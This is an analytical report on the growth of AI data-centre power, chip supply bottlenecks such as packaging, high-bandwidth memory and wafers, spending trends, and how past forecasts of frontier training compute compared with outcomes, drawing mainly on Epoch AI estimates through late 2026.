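Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, growing by a factor of 2.3 a year. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. Dividing the second factor by the first suggests that computing capacity per watt has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

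Current plans suggest slower growth. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which would have 2,263 megawatts of IT power by the second quarter of 2028. The whole facility would need about 2.7 gigawatts, which is what the record would be if it doubled every year from Colossus. But today's record is already above that trend, so reaching 2.7 gigawatts by then means growth of only 1.7 times a year. The record would then have to grow about 1.8 times a year to reach 9 gigawatts by June 2030. Epoch AI lists planned sites only once construction has begun, so its list could be missing some that will open in 2029 or 2030.

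### Why a connection takes so long

A developer who wants grid power applies to a utility or grid operator. The application waits in a queue until engineers can study whether the existing power stations and transmission lines can serve the site without causing shortages or overloads elsewhere. If the grid needs strengthening, the developer also has to wait for new lines, which must cross other people's land, and for transformers, which reduce the lines' high voltage to a level the site can use. Manufacturers build large transformers and gas turbines to order.

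The queue for grid connections contains many projects that nobody will build. In August 2026, ERCOT, which operates the main Texas grid, had requests for about 474 gigawatts, according to *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026). The highest demand the grid has ever served is a little over 90 gigawatts. When ERCOT sorted requests in September, it put 66 gigawatts in its top category and 128 in a second one, and excluded 302 from its first group study, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

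Holding a place in the grid connection queue costs little compared with building a data center. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) gives the required security as $50,000 per megawatt for most large projects. That is $50 million for a 1-gigawatt site, which costs about $30 billion to build and equip. A developer unsure where to build can apply in several places, and engineers then have to study connections that may never be used. Forecasters who count queued requests as future supply will therefore greatly overestimate it.

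New power stations take longer still. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a developer willing to pay could add a large amount of gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to. The most recent American power stations above 3 gigawatts had taken about five years. Buying power from an existing plant is quicker, but most of that power is probably already committed. Two utilities also challenged Amazon's nuclear contract in Pennsylvania, arguing that Amazon would avoid paying its share of grid costs.

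### How builders avoid the wait

Delay is expensive because the chips cost more than the rest of the site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. If the hardware stays useful for five years, leaving a gigawatt idle for one month wastes about $430 million of it. A builder can therefore pay a high price for electricity that arrives early.

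The best-documented case is the first Colossus, whose first phase xAI says it built in 122 days in a former appliance factory in Memphis. Using an existing building saves months of clearing land and putting up walls and roofs, so the 122 days are not comparable with the time needed to build on an empty field. Epoch AI dates the site's first 100,000 H100-equivalents to September 2024 and the second 100,000 to February 2025.

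At first, the grid could not supply xAI's whole site. According to EPRI, xAI expected to draw 300 megawatts from the grid by autumn 2025 and used gas generators to make up the difference until then. The generators let xAI run some of its chips more than half a year earlier than grid power alone would have allowed. Larger projects also use on-site gas. Satellite images of OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, show gas turbines beside the buildings.

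Batteries help less. EPRI cites a Tom's Hardware article whose headline describes Colossus as backed by Tesla batteries. Batteries can cover an interruption or a short peak in demand, but they have to recharge, so they can't replace a power supply during months of training.

Building a site in phases lets the first chips run long before it is finished. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for Abilene, and the last value comes from Epoch's later overview.

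| Date | Computing capacity at Abilene (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 130,000 |
| December 2025 | 250,000 |
| May 2026 | 510,000 |
| November 2026 | 1,019,000 |

OpenAI had an eighth of the November capacity more than a year earlier. Building a campus in phases also makes announcements hard to interpret. A company may advertise the final size of a campus together with the opening date of its first building, and a forecaster who combines the two will expect far too much computing power on that date.

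More efficient cooling lets a site run more chips on the same power supply. Racks of recent AI chips give off too much heat for air alone to remove easily, so builders pass liquid close to the chips and cool it outside. Abilene cools it with air-cooled chillers, which use large fans, while Google's site in Omaha uses cooling towers, which evaporate water. Evaporation generally takes less electricity, but it uses water, which is scarce in some communities. With a total supply of 1 gigawatt, a facility that needs 1.4 times the power its computing equipment uses can run 714 megawatts of that equipment. If it needs only 1.2 times, it can run 833 megawatts, 17% more.

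A data centre can also reduce its demand at peak hours. Utilities size the grid for a few very hot or cold hours a year, so a site that cuts its use in those hours may not need new lines or power stations. Training suits this better than most work because developers already save their progress regularly. Stopping completely for 50 hours a year would lose only 0.6% of the year. EPRI treats such flexibility as something grid planners should prepare for, but doesn't name a frontier site that already does it. Reducing demand is less attractive if the chips serve customers, who may want answers during those hours.

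### Forecast dates and actual dates

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that the sites it tracked would take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt. The 1-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. The announcement also used construction progress and company documents to forecast when five sites would each reach 1 gigawatt of total facility power. A year later, those forecasts can be compared with Epoch AI's newer estimates.

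| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Estimated whole-facility power, November 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | 1.24 GW | Reached around February or March |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | 1.32 GW | Reached between April and September |
| Fayetteville, near Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | 0.76 GW | Not reached |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | Under 0.7 GW | Not reached |
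| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | 0.99–1.15 GW | Probably reached, after May |

The dates in the last column are approximate because they are based on the assumption that each site's power grew in proportion to its computing capacity, for which Epoch AI gives dated estimates. On that basis, Colossus 2 had only about 0.7 gigawatts in early April, so its first gigawatt took roughly 13 to 18 months instead of 12. That is still very fast for a project of this size.

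Forecasts for the next few months were more accurate than forecasts for completion. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the first phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in March 2026, and its records show the site running by mid-April. It expected the whole campus to be ready by September 2027, but now expects it in the second quarter of 2028, a delay of at least seven months added in a year.

### Checking progress from above

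Satellite images provide evidence that doesn't depend on company announcements. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites show when builders clear land and put up buildings, and commercial images with pixels of 30 cm or less show individual cooling units. Epoch AI normally assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. If the cooling or power equipment is not in place by then, Epoch AI doesn't count the building as operating until there is evidence of both.

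Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives an estimate of the power:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates a unit's cooling capacity from its type, size, and the number and diameter of its fans, using a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. For seven cooling towers at Google's Omaha site, the model gave 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

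Permits are the other main source and, unlike images, show what a company intends to build. Data centres usually have emergency diesel generators, so they need air quality permits, which list the generators' number and size. Gas turbines need such permits too, and the applications often include site plans and the number of buildings.

Using several sources reduces the error in estimates of a data center's power. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power per building, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. But misidentifying the equipment can cause a large error. The analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at Fairwater Wisconsin for cooling towers, and their model gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building. Some of Amazon's buildings have no visible cooling units to base an estimate on.

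Estimates can also change after publication, as the figures for Meta's Prometheus suggest. Epoch AI's earlier data put the site at 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, the record at that time. In its overview from late November, Prometheus is not among the five largest sites, so its estimate can be no higher than the fifth site's 637,000. A revised estimate is a more likely reason for the drop than the removal of chips. Prometheus may therefore have missed its forecast partly because the original estimate was too high, not only because construction was slow.

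### Opposition, permits and the Texas pause

The workarounds that save the most time also attract opposition. Gas turbines make noise and pollute the air for people living nearby. In June 2025, according to a TechCrunch headline that EPRI cites, xAI faced a lawsuit for operating more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines without permits. If courts or regulators require permits before such turbines start, builders lose part of the time that on-site generation saves.

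The largest intervention so far came in Texas, where Epoch AI tracks 14 large AI sites, more than in any other state. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told state regulators and the grid operator, ERCOT, to stop approving data centre connections until they had completed an audit (Webb, 2026, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*). The same day, ERCOT paused its first group study of large electricity users and its approvals to switch on data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. Developers had to disclose their subsidies, owners, power sources and expected use of electricity and water.

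The order might not cover sites that generate all their own power, or sites in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Mondaq advised developers in a hurry to consider starting without an ERCOT connection. But on 21 September Abbott also stopped the state's environmental agency from issuing permits to data centres until the audit was complete (covered in DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*). For the next eight weeks, even developers who avoided the grid could not get an environmental permit if they needed one.

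Only the pause on permits has publicly ended. The governor's office told the agency on 13 November that ERCOT had finished gathering information about effects on communities, and the agency was issuing permits again by 16 November. National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that the pause on grid connections was over, although news stories reported that Texas had lifted its freeze. ERCOT's reports were due on 10 December, and the state's utility commission planned to discuss them a week later.

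The pause mainly affects sites that would open in 2027 or later, since those already running keep their connections. It also makes Texas harder to forecast. Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, reported that officials had warned the pause could affect ERCOT's next long-term demand forecast. In the longer run, the audit could help serious projects by removing speculative ones from the queue. Loudoun County, Virginia, also slowed new projects when its board voted in September 2026 to pause new data centre applications.

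### Has power limited a frontier training run?

Some evidence suggests that power supply has already constrained AI data centers. xAI brought in gas generators for Colossus, probably because the grid could not supply enough power in time. Microsoft says its Fairwater sites are far apart because of the availability of land and power. Delays at several gigawatt-scale sites are also consistent with a power constraint, although public records rarely show whether electricity, construction or chips caused them.

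There is better evidence that power has not capped the size of a run. xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 at Colossus despite the slow grid connection, and Grok 4 is still the largest known run. Colossus 2 now has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, enough to repeat Grok 4's training computation in about two weeks at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization. EPRI's growth rates imply that the largest run of November 2026 needs roughly 420 to 700 megawatts, and at least two sites have more than that. EPRI also suggested in 2025 that developers were still planning very large single campuses because they had not yet used up the sites with good grid connections.

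Total supply has also grown quickly. EPRI assumed that AI data centres worldwide had 10 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and that this would grow by 60–70% a year, which gives 19 to 27 gigawatts by late 2026. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have 19.6 gigawatts, and Epoch AI estimates that they hold about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. If they have the same share of its power capacity, the world total is around 43 gigawatts, though the share is uncertain enough that the total could be anywhere from 25 to 65 gigawatts.

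Power may still have limited training indirectly. A company without enough capacity to serve all its customers might use less of it for training, and outsiders would see only a smaller model or a later release. Developers have disclosed too little since 2025 to rule this out.

On the public evidence, power has probably delayed some clusters but has not determined the size of any known frontier run. Delays still matter to a forecast. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, a three-month delay to every large run makes the largest run on any given date about 30% smaller than the trend predicts.

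## Can enough chips be made and paid for?

Chip makers have raised output at a rate near the top of the range that Epoch AI forecast in 2024. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since then. The largest developers' computing power has grown faster because they have taken a rising share of the world's chips. At recent rates, that source of growth will run out around 2029.

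### What goes into an AI chip

An accelerator needs three inputs that very few companies can supply: logic wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers, the 12-inch silicon discs that carry processor dies. One wafer yields about 28 working H100 dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. TSMC then joins the dies and memory using CoWoS, the main form of advanced packaging. CoWoS places them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with wiring dense enough for HBM's many connections.

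A chip is useless if any input is missing, so the scarcest one sets the output:

chips = the smallest of (*dies* ÷ dies per chip), (*memory* ÷ memory per chip) and (*packaging wafers* × chips per packaging wafer)

A production shortage affects chip sales after a delay. Epoch AI assumes that a die leaves the wafer plant about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale.

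### How the 2024 forecast was built

In its 2024 report, Epoch AI forecast that the output of AI processor dies would grow by 30% to 100% a year until 2030. The low end came from TSMC, which expected demand for AI servers to grow by 50% a year. Epoch took this to mean about 35% more chips a year, after allowing for rising prices. The chip designer AMD expected faster growth, equivalent to about 60% more chips a year. TSMC planned to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026, and its recent expansions had ranged from 30% to 100%. Forecasts for HBM growth were similar, at 45% to 60% a year.

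The analysts did not expect wafers to be the main limit. They assumed that leading-edge wafer production would grow by only 5% to 20% a year, for a total of 10 to 37 million wafers by 2030, and that data-centre GPUs would use a fifth of them.

The forecast then narrows world chip output down to a single training run. One company gets 10% to 40% of the chips and uses 80% of its share for training. The 80% figure assumes that serving last year's model takes as much compute as training it did, and that training compute grows fourfold a year. This year's training then takes four units of compute for every unit used for serving, so its share is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80%.

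The median result was 100 million H100-equivalents for one run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The range was 20 to 400 million. The run on Epoch AI's trend line needs far fewer chips. With 8-bit arithmetic, 40% utilization and six months of training (1.6 × 10⁷ seconds), 16 million H100s would be enough:

16 × 10⁶ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1.6 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The median forecast therefore left a margin of about six.

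### Testing the forecast

Chip sales in the first year exceeded projections. The 2024 report cited projections of 1.5 to 2 million H100 shipments that year. Epoch AI now estimates that Nvidia sold 2.7 million H100s and H200s (a version with more memory), plus 200,000 of the newer B200s.

For later years, the growth of 2.5 times a year can't be compared directly with the forecast, which counted dies and treated improvements in performance separately. The 2.5 includes both. Nvidia's sales in late 2024, when the two-die B200 arrived, show how much the choice of unit matters. The table leaves out the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, and counts each B200 as 2.5 H100-equivalents.

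| Nvidia's sales | Third quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 791,000 | 882,000 | 12% |
| Dies | 791,000 | 1,084,000 | 37% |
| H100-equivalents | 791,000 | 1,184,000 | 50% |

The same applies to Google's TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled, so the average chip became about 20% faster.

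Packaging capacity is a better measure of the whole industry's physical output, because nearly all high-end accelerators are packaged using TSMC's CoWoS process. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI relies on analysts' estimates. The growth rates below use the midpoint of each estimated range.

| End of year | Packaging wafers a month | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
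| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 159% |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 87% |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | 43% |

If capacity rose steadily between these dates, the average for the year was about 26,000 wafers a month in 2024 and 85,000 in 2026. That is growth of 1.8 times a year. Dividing it out of the growth in computing power gives

2.5 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 1.4 times a year

for the improvement in performance per packaging wafer, which is the rate at which the 2024 report expected chips to improve. Physical output thus grew by about 80% a year, within the forecast range and well above its middle. The comparison is rough, since the two growth rates cover slightly different periods and the estimate for 2026 was made before the year ended.

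The forecast of 5% to 20% growth in leading-edge wafer production was too low. Epoch AI's later estimates put world production at 2.5 million wafers in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, an increase of 53%. Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue by a fixed price per wafer, so higher prices could explain part of the increase, but even a 10% price rise would leave growth at about 40%. The extra wafers didn't raise chip output much, because packaging and memory were the tighter limits, as the 2024 report had predicted.

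Growth in output may be slowing. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, as Nvidia sold H100s to meet the demand that followed ChatGPT. A forecast that extended that year's growth would have been far too high. Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not reported any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. If packaging grows by 43% a year and performance per packaging wafer by 40%, computing power will double each year.

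Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Even if one training run could use only a fifth of all the chips in the world in 2030, the forecast for that year would still be achievable.

| Chips for one run in 2030 (H100-equivalents) | World total needed | Growth needed each year from 2025 |
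|---|---|---|
| 20 million (low end of the forecast) | 100 million | 1.4 |
| 100 million (median) | 500 million | 1.9 |
| 400 million (high end) | 2 billion | 2.5 |

The world total grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. At that pace it would pass the high end.

### How suppliers got round the shortages

Packaging was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. TSMC had opened a large packaging plant in 2023, designed for up to 83,000 wafers a month, and the shortage eased during 2025 as TSMC added capacity. Memory then became the main bottleneck.

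| Input | When it was tightest | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | Late 2024 to early 2025 | 80–85% by late 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | From 2025, probably through 2027 | Nearly all in late 2025 |
| Leading-edge wafers | Not yet, but tightening | About 11% in 2024 and 2025 |

A separate analysis by Epoch AI puts the 2025 figures at over 90% for both packaging and memory, and about 12% for wafers. The two analyses rest on different assumptions about unfinished stock and about when each chip used its parts, so their results could differ by a few percentage points for that reason alone.

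AI chips use only a ninth of leading-edge wafers, so Nvidia can get more by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. It can't get more HBM this way, because hardly anyone else buys it, and the extra supply has to come from new production.

Memory makers found some of that production quickly by converting lines that made ordinary memory, and much of the growth in HBM between 2023 and 2024 came from these conversions. But a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, according to the consultancy Creative Strategies' *Memory's $200B Inflection* (2026). A line that made 3 million gigabytes of ordinary memory would make only about 1 million of HBM. Servers need both kinds, so converting lines shifts part of the shortage to ordinary memory.

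Export controls also freed some HBM for American designers, a gain that can happen only once. Samsung shipped an estimated $1.4 billion of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, nearly a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world market that quarter. New American rules then ended those sales, which is part of why the four designers' share of HBM jumped in early 2025. The jump therefore overstates how much their own demand had grown.

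Newer chips use more memory, which makes the shortage worse. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, slightly more than twice the H200's 141. The four designers spent $30 billion more on components in 2025 than in 2024, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%.

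Google puts memory's share even higher, at more than 75% of the hardware cost of an AI server, according to TrendForce's *Google Says Memory Tops 75% of Server BOM* (2026). That figure covers whole servers, which also contain ordinary memory, so it doesn't contradict Epoch AI's. Google was also presenting chips designed to ease the problem, which gave it a reason to emphasize memory. Creative Strategies reports that memory's share of the cost of standard servers rose similarly, from about 30% to 65–70% in under two years.

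All three HBM makers have effectively sold out. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines. New lines take time to add supply, which is one reason to believe Epoch AI's report that the shortage will last through 2027.

### What custom chips do and don't solve

Several large buyers now design their own accelerators. Google has used TPUs for years and has begun selling them to others. SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, reported that Anthropic alone wanted at least a million TPUs. Broadcom has also started shipping a chip for OpenAI, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

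Custom chips face the same physical shortages as Nvidia's, because they need the same wafers, packaging and memory, but they cost less. Epoch AI estimates that a TPU v6e, a 2024 model, costs about $4,100 to produce and has 0.93 times the computing power of an H100, which it values at $25,000. The H100 figure is a sale price, so much of the difference is Nvidia's profit. A company that designs its own chips can keep part of that profit and spend it on more hardware.

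The comparison depends on peak speed, but Epoch AI considers such conversions most accurate for training, which depends mainly on arithmetic speed.

### The next shortage

Leading-edge wafers could be the next input to become scarce. The four designers used about 420,000 of them in 2025, or 11% of the 3.8 million produced across two generations of manufacturing, known as 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre. Nvidia's Rubin chips move to the newer 3-nanometre process, which accounted for only 1.4 million of those wafers. If all four designers' chips had been on the 3-nanometre process, they would have needed 30% of its output. After one more year of 80% growth they would need more than half, unless TSMC expanded the process in the meantime.

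AI chips could take up most of a manufacturing process, as Apple's chips did in 2023, when Apple used around 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometre production. Epoch AI's 2024 report estimated that if AI chips took all the wafers at 5 nanometres and below until 2030, training runs could reach 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, several times to ten times larger than in its main forecast. Once AI chips have displaced TSMC's other orders, their output can grow only as fast as TSMC adds wafer plants.

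### How one developer can outgrow the industry

OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. OpenAI could grow faster because it began with a small share of the world's chips and could increase it. The table uses Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates of the compute that five developers had at the end of 2025. Their shares of the world total depend on how long buyers take to install chips. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025. If it takes six months, about 12 million were.

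| Developer | H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13 million | 38% | 51% |

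OpenAI's figure is the most reliable, because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The figures for Google and Meta are less certain, because both companies also use their chips for other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

Few developers own the chips they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. A developer with enough revenue can therefore expand by outbidding other customers, without waiting for new chip factories. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year.

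This kind of growth has an obvious end. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* imagines two companies that together have 20% of the world's compute and grow by 4 times a year while the world total grows by 3. Their share after *t* years is

20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Since that article, Epoch AI has found that world capacity grew by only 2.6 times in the year to November 2026. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with this lower rate.

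| Years after the end of 2025 | Share if the world grows 3 times a year | Share if it grows 2.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 31% |
| 2 | 36% | 47% |
| 3 | 47% | 73% |
| 4 | 63% | over 100% |

At the lower rate, the two companies would reach 80% in early 2029. They would probably have to slow down before then, because Google, Meta and Chinese developers also want chips. If rivals held them to half of the world's compute, their growth would fall to the industry's rate in early 2028.

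If developers add compute more slowly, their largest training runs may not slow immediately, because a company can give its biggest run a larger share of its compute. OpenAI, however, reduced research's share from more than half of its compute in 2024 to about half in 2025, with the rest serving customers. Most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. The 80% that the 2024 forecast assigned to training therefore looks high for a company with a billion users, unless it moves chips to training for a few months at a time.

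### Do larger projects slow growth?

Epoch AI also predicts a slowdown, but attributes it to longer lead times, since larger projects involve new tasks. It guesses that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. This would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

| Main task | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
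| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From the first row to the last, investment rises 10,000-fold and the lead time rises by four to five years, or slightly more than a year for each tenfold increase in investment.

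Long lead times slow growth only if investors wait to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. Otherwise, a company could order several years of expansion at once, and new capacity would arrive every year. Epoch AI thinks investors will wait, because the sums are huge and the returns uncertain. It cites, for example, Sam Altman's attempt in early 2024 to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, which investors and chip makers met with disbelief.

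Spending in 2026 has not followed this prediction. When Epoch AI published the argument in 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that rate, the $16 billion it reportedly spent in 2025 would rise to $35 billion in 2026, and longer lead times should have kept spending below that. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion, about three times as much as in 2025. Part of the increase may be inflation, since the price of renting a GPU for an hour has risen by about 30% this year. But outside forecasts put OpenAI's power capacity at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would also be roughly three times as much as a year earlier.

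Developers avoided the delay partly by renting capacity that others had already built, and investors soon saw evidence of returns. Anthropic's annualized revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But one year is a weak test of a forecast that runs to 2035. The longest lead times in the table are for new chip factories, and developers have not yet used up the output of existing ones. If they do so around 2029, any new factory due to open by then would already have to be under way.

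The argument comes with several caveats. Better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's value before its release. Builders can shorten lead times, as xAI did with Colossus, or apply for permits before they have the money. Robots and AI systems might speed up construction. But the analysis could have missed bottlenecks, such as a lack of trained workers, that would make the slowdown worse.

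The article also says the effect could be smaller, with each tenfold increase adding 4 months instead of 8. This doesn't match its central guess of a year, given elsewhere. If the total delay shrinks in proportion, 4 months per step would postpone the trillion-dollar cluster by less than two years instead of five.

### How long can spending grow?

The growth in chip supply has depended on a steep rise in spending. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown by about 70% a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. Together these give

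1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5 times a year

which equals the measured growth in the computing power of chips sold. The exact match is partly luck, since capital spending also covers buildings and the gain in performance per dollar was very uneven.

In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to cover the difference. Outside investors are already paying for some of the hardware. According to CRN, Broadcom has arranged with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first part was $35 billion for 1 gigawatt, and at that price 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion.

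World spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI, or almost 1% of everything the world produces. Suppose that the leading developers run out of share to gain and still want to grow by 4 times a year. The whole industry would then have to grow that fast. If performance per dollar improves by 40% a year, spending would have to rise by

4 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 2.9 times a year

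It would grow from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $8 trillion in 2029, around 8% of current world output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI greatly accelerates the economy.

Training runs could keep growing even if spending on chips stopped growing. If the world's total AI chip capacity grows 2.6-fold during 2026, it will end the year at about 52 million H100-equivalents, 32 million of them new. If annual spending then stays constant and performance per dollar improves by 40% a year, the next four years will add 45, 63, 88 and 123 million, for a total of about 370 million at the end of 2030, assuming no chips are retired. A fifth of that is 74 million, more than four times what the trend-line run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP requires. Even at four times the efficiency of an H100, 370 million H100-equivalents would need almost 160 gigawatts, so electricity would probably run short before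 chips did.

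## Which forecasts of training compute have failed, and why?

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated the compute used in the largest training runs. Extrapolating the growth rate of 2012–2017 would have overestimated the largest run of mid-2025 by a factor of at least 1,000. Sceptics were right that such growth could not last, but some of them greatly underestimated the growth that followed. Forecasts of chips and data centres, which outsiders can count, have been more accurate.

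This section compares forecasts for 2025 with Grok 4, the largest known run, which used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates Grok 4's training cost at around $500 million. Scores for 2026 are provisional because developers may have made larger runs without disclosing them.

### The 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute of the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. OpenAI made no forecast for 2025 but argued that the trend could continue for several more years, because the largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. It expected cost and chip physics to end the trend eventually.

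*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) quotes Greg Brockman of OpenAI telling a congressional committee that the company expected the trend in training compute to continue for five years with existing hardware technology.

The last systems in OpenAI's data were AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, took 1,860 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the total was 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Carrying the trend forward 93 months to July 2025 gives

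1.6 × 10²³ × 2^(93/3.4) ≈ 3 × 10³¹ FLOP

or more than 50,000 times Grok 4. AlphaGo Zero is an unfavourable starting point, however, because it was unusually large for its time. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, put the trend line at 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Starting from there gives about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP for July 2025, still 1,000 times too high.

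Brockman's five-year forecast ran to mid-2023, when GPT-4 was the largest known model. From the same two starting points, it implies training runs using roughly 130 and 8,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's.

OpenAI's "AI and Compute" trend ended at about the time OpenAI published it. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend implied about ten doublings. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, not quite twice as much as AlphaGo Zero two and a half years earlier.

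OpenAI's worked examples help explain the break. AlexNet's developers used two GPUs for about five and a half days in 2012. A later project, which trained 12,800 small networks in search of a better design, used 800 GPUs for 28 days. It used 400 times as many GPUs for 5 times as long, and each GPU was 2.7 times as fast. Because the GPUs already existed, developers could make such a jump once they had the money and the software to run many in parallel. A second 400-fold increase would have taken 320,000 GPUs, more than Colossus had when xAI trained Grok 4 there.

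### When would the trend become unaffordable?

Carey asked how long anyone could pay for growth this fast. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including experiments, and that the cost of a given amount of computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest run would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He thought a technology company might spend up to $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google at the time, and the American government up to $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share it had spent on the Manhattan Project.

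On these assumptions, companies could keep up with the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government for 5 to 6. Chips that made computation another 1,000 times cheaper would add 3 to 4 years. (Carey's formula for combining the two rates is slightly wrong, but correcting it shortens the companies' limit by only three or four months.)

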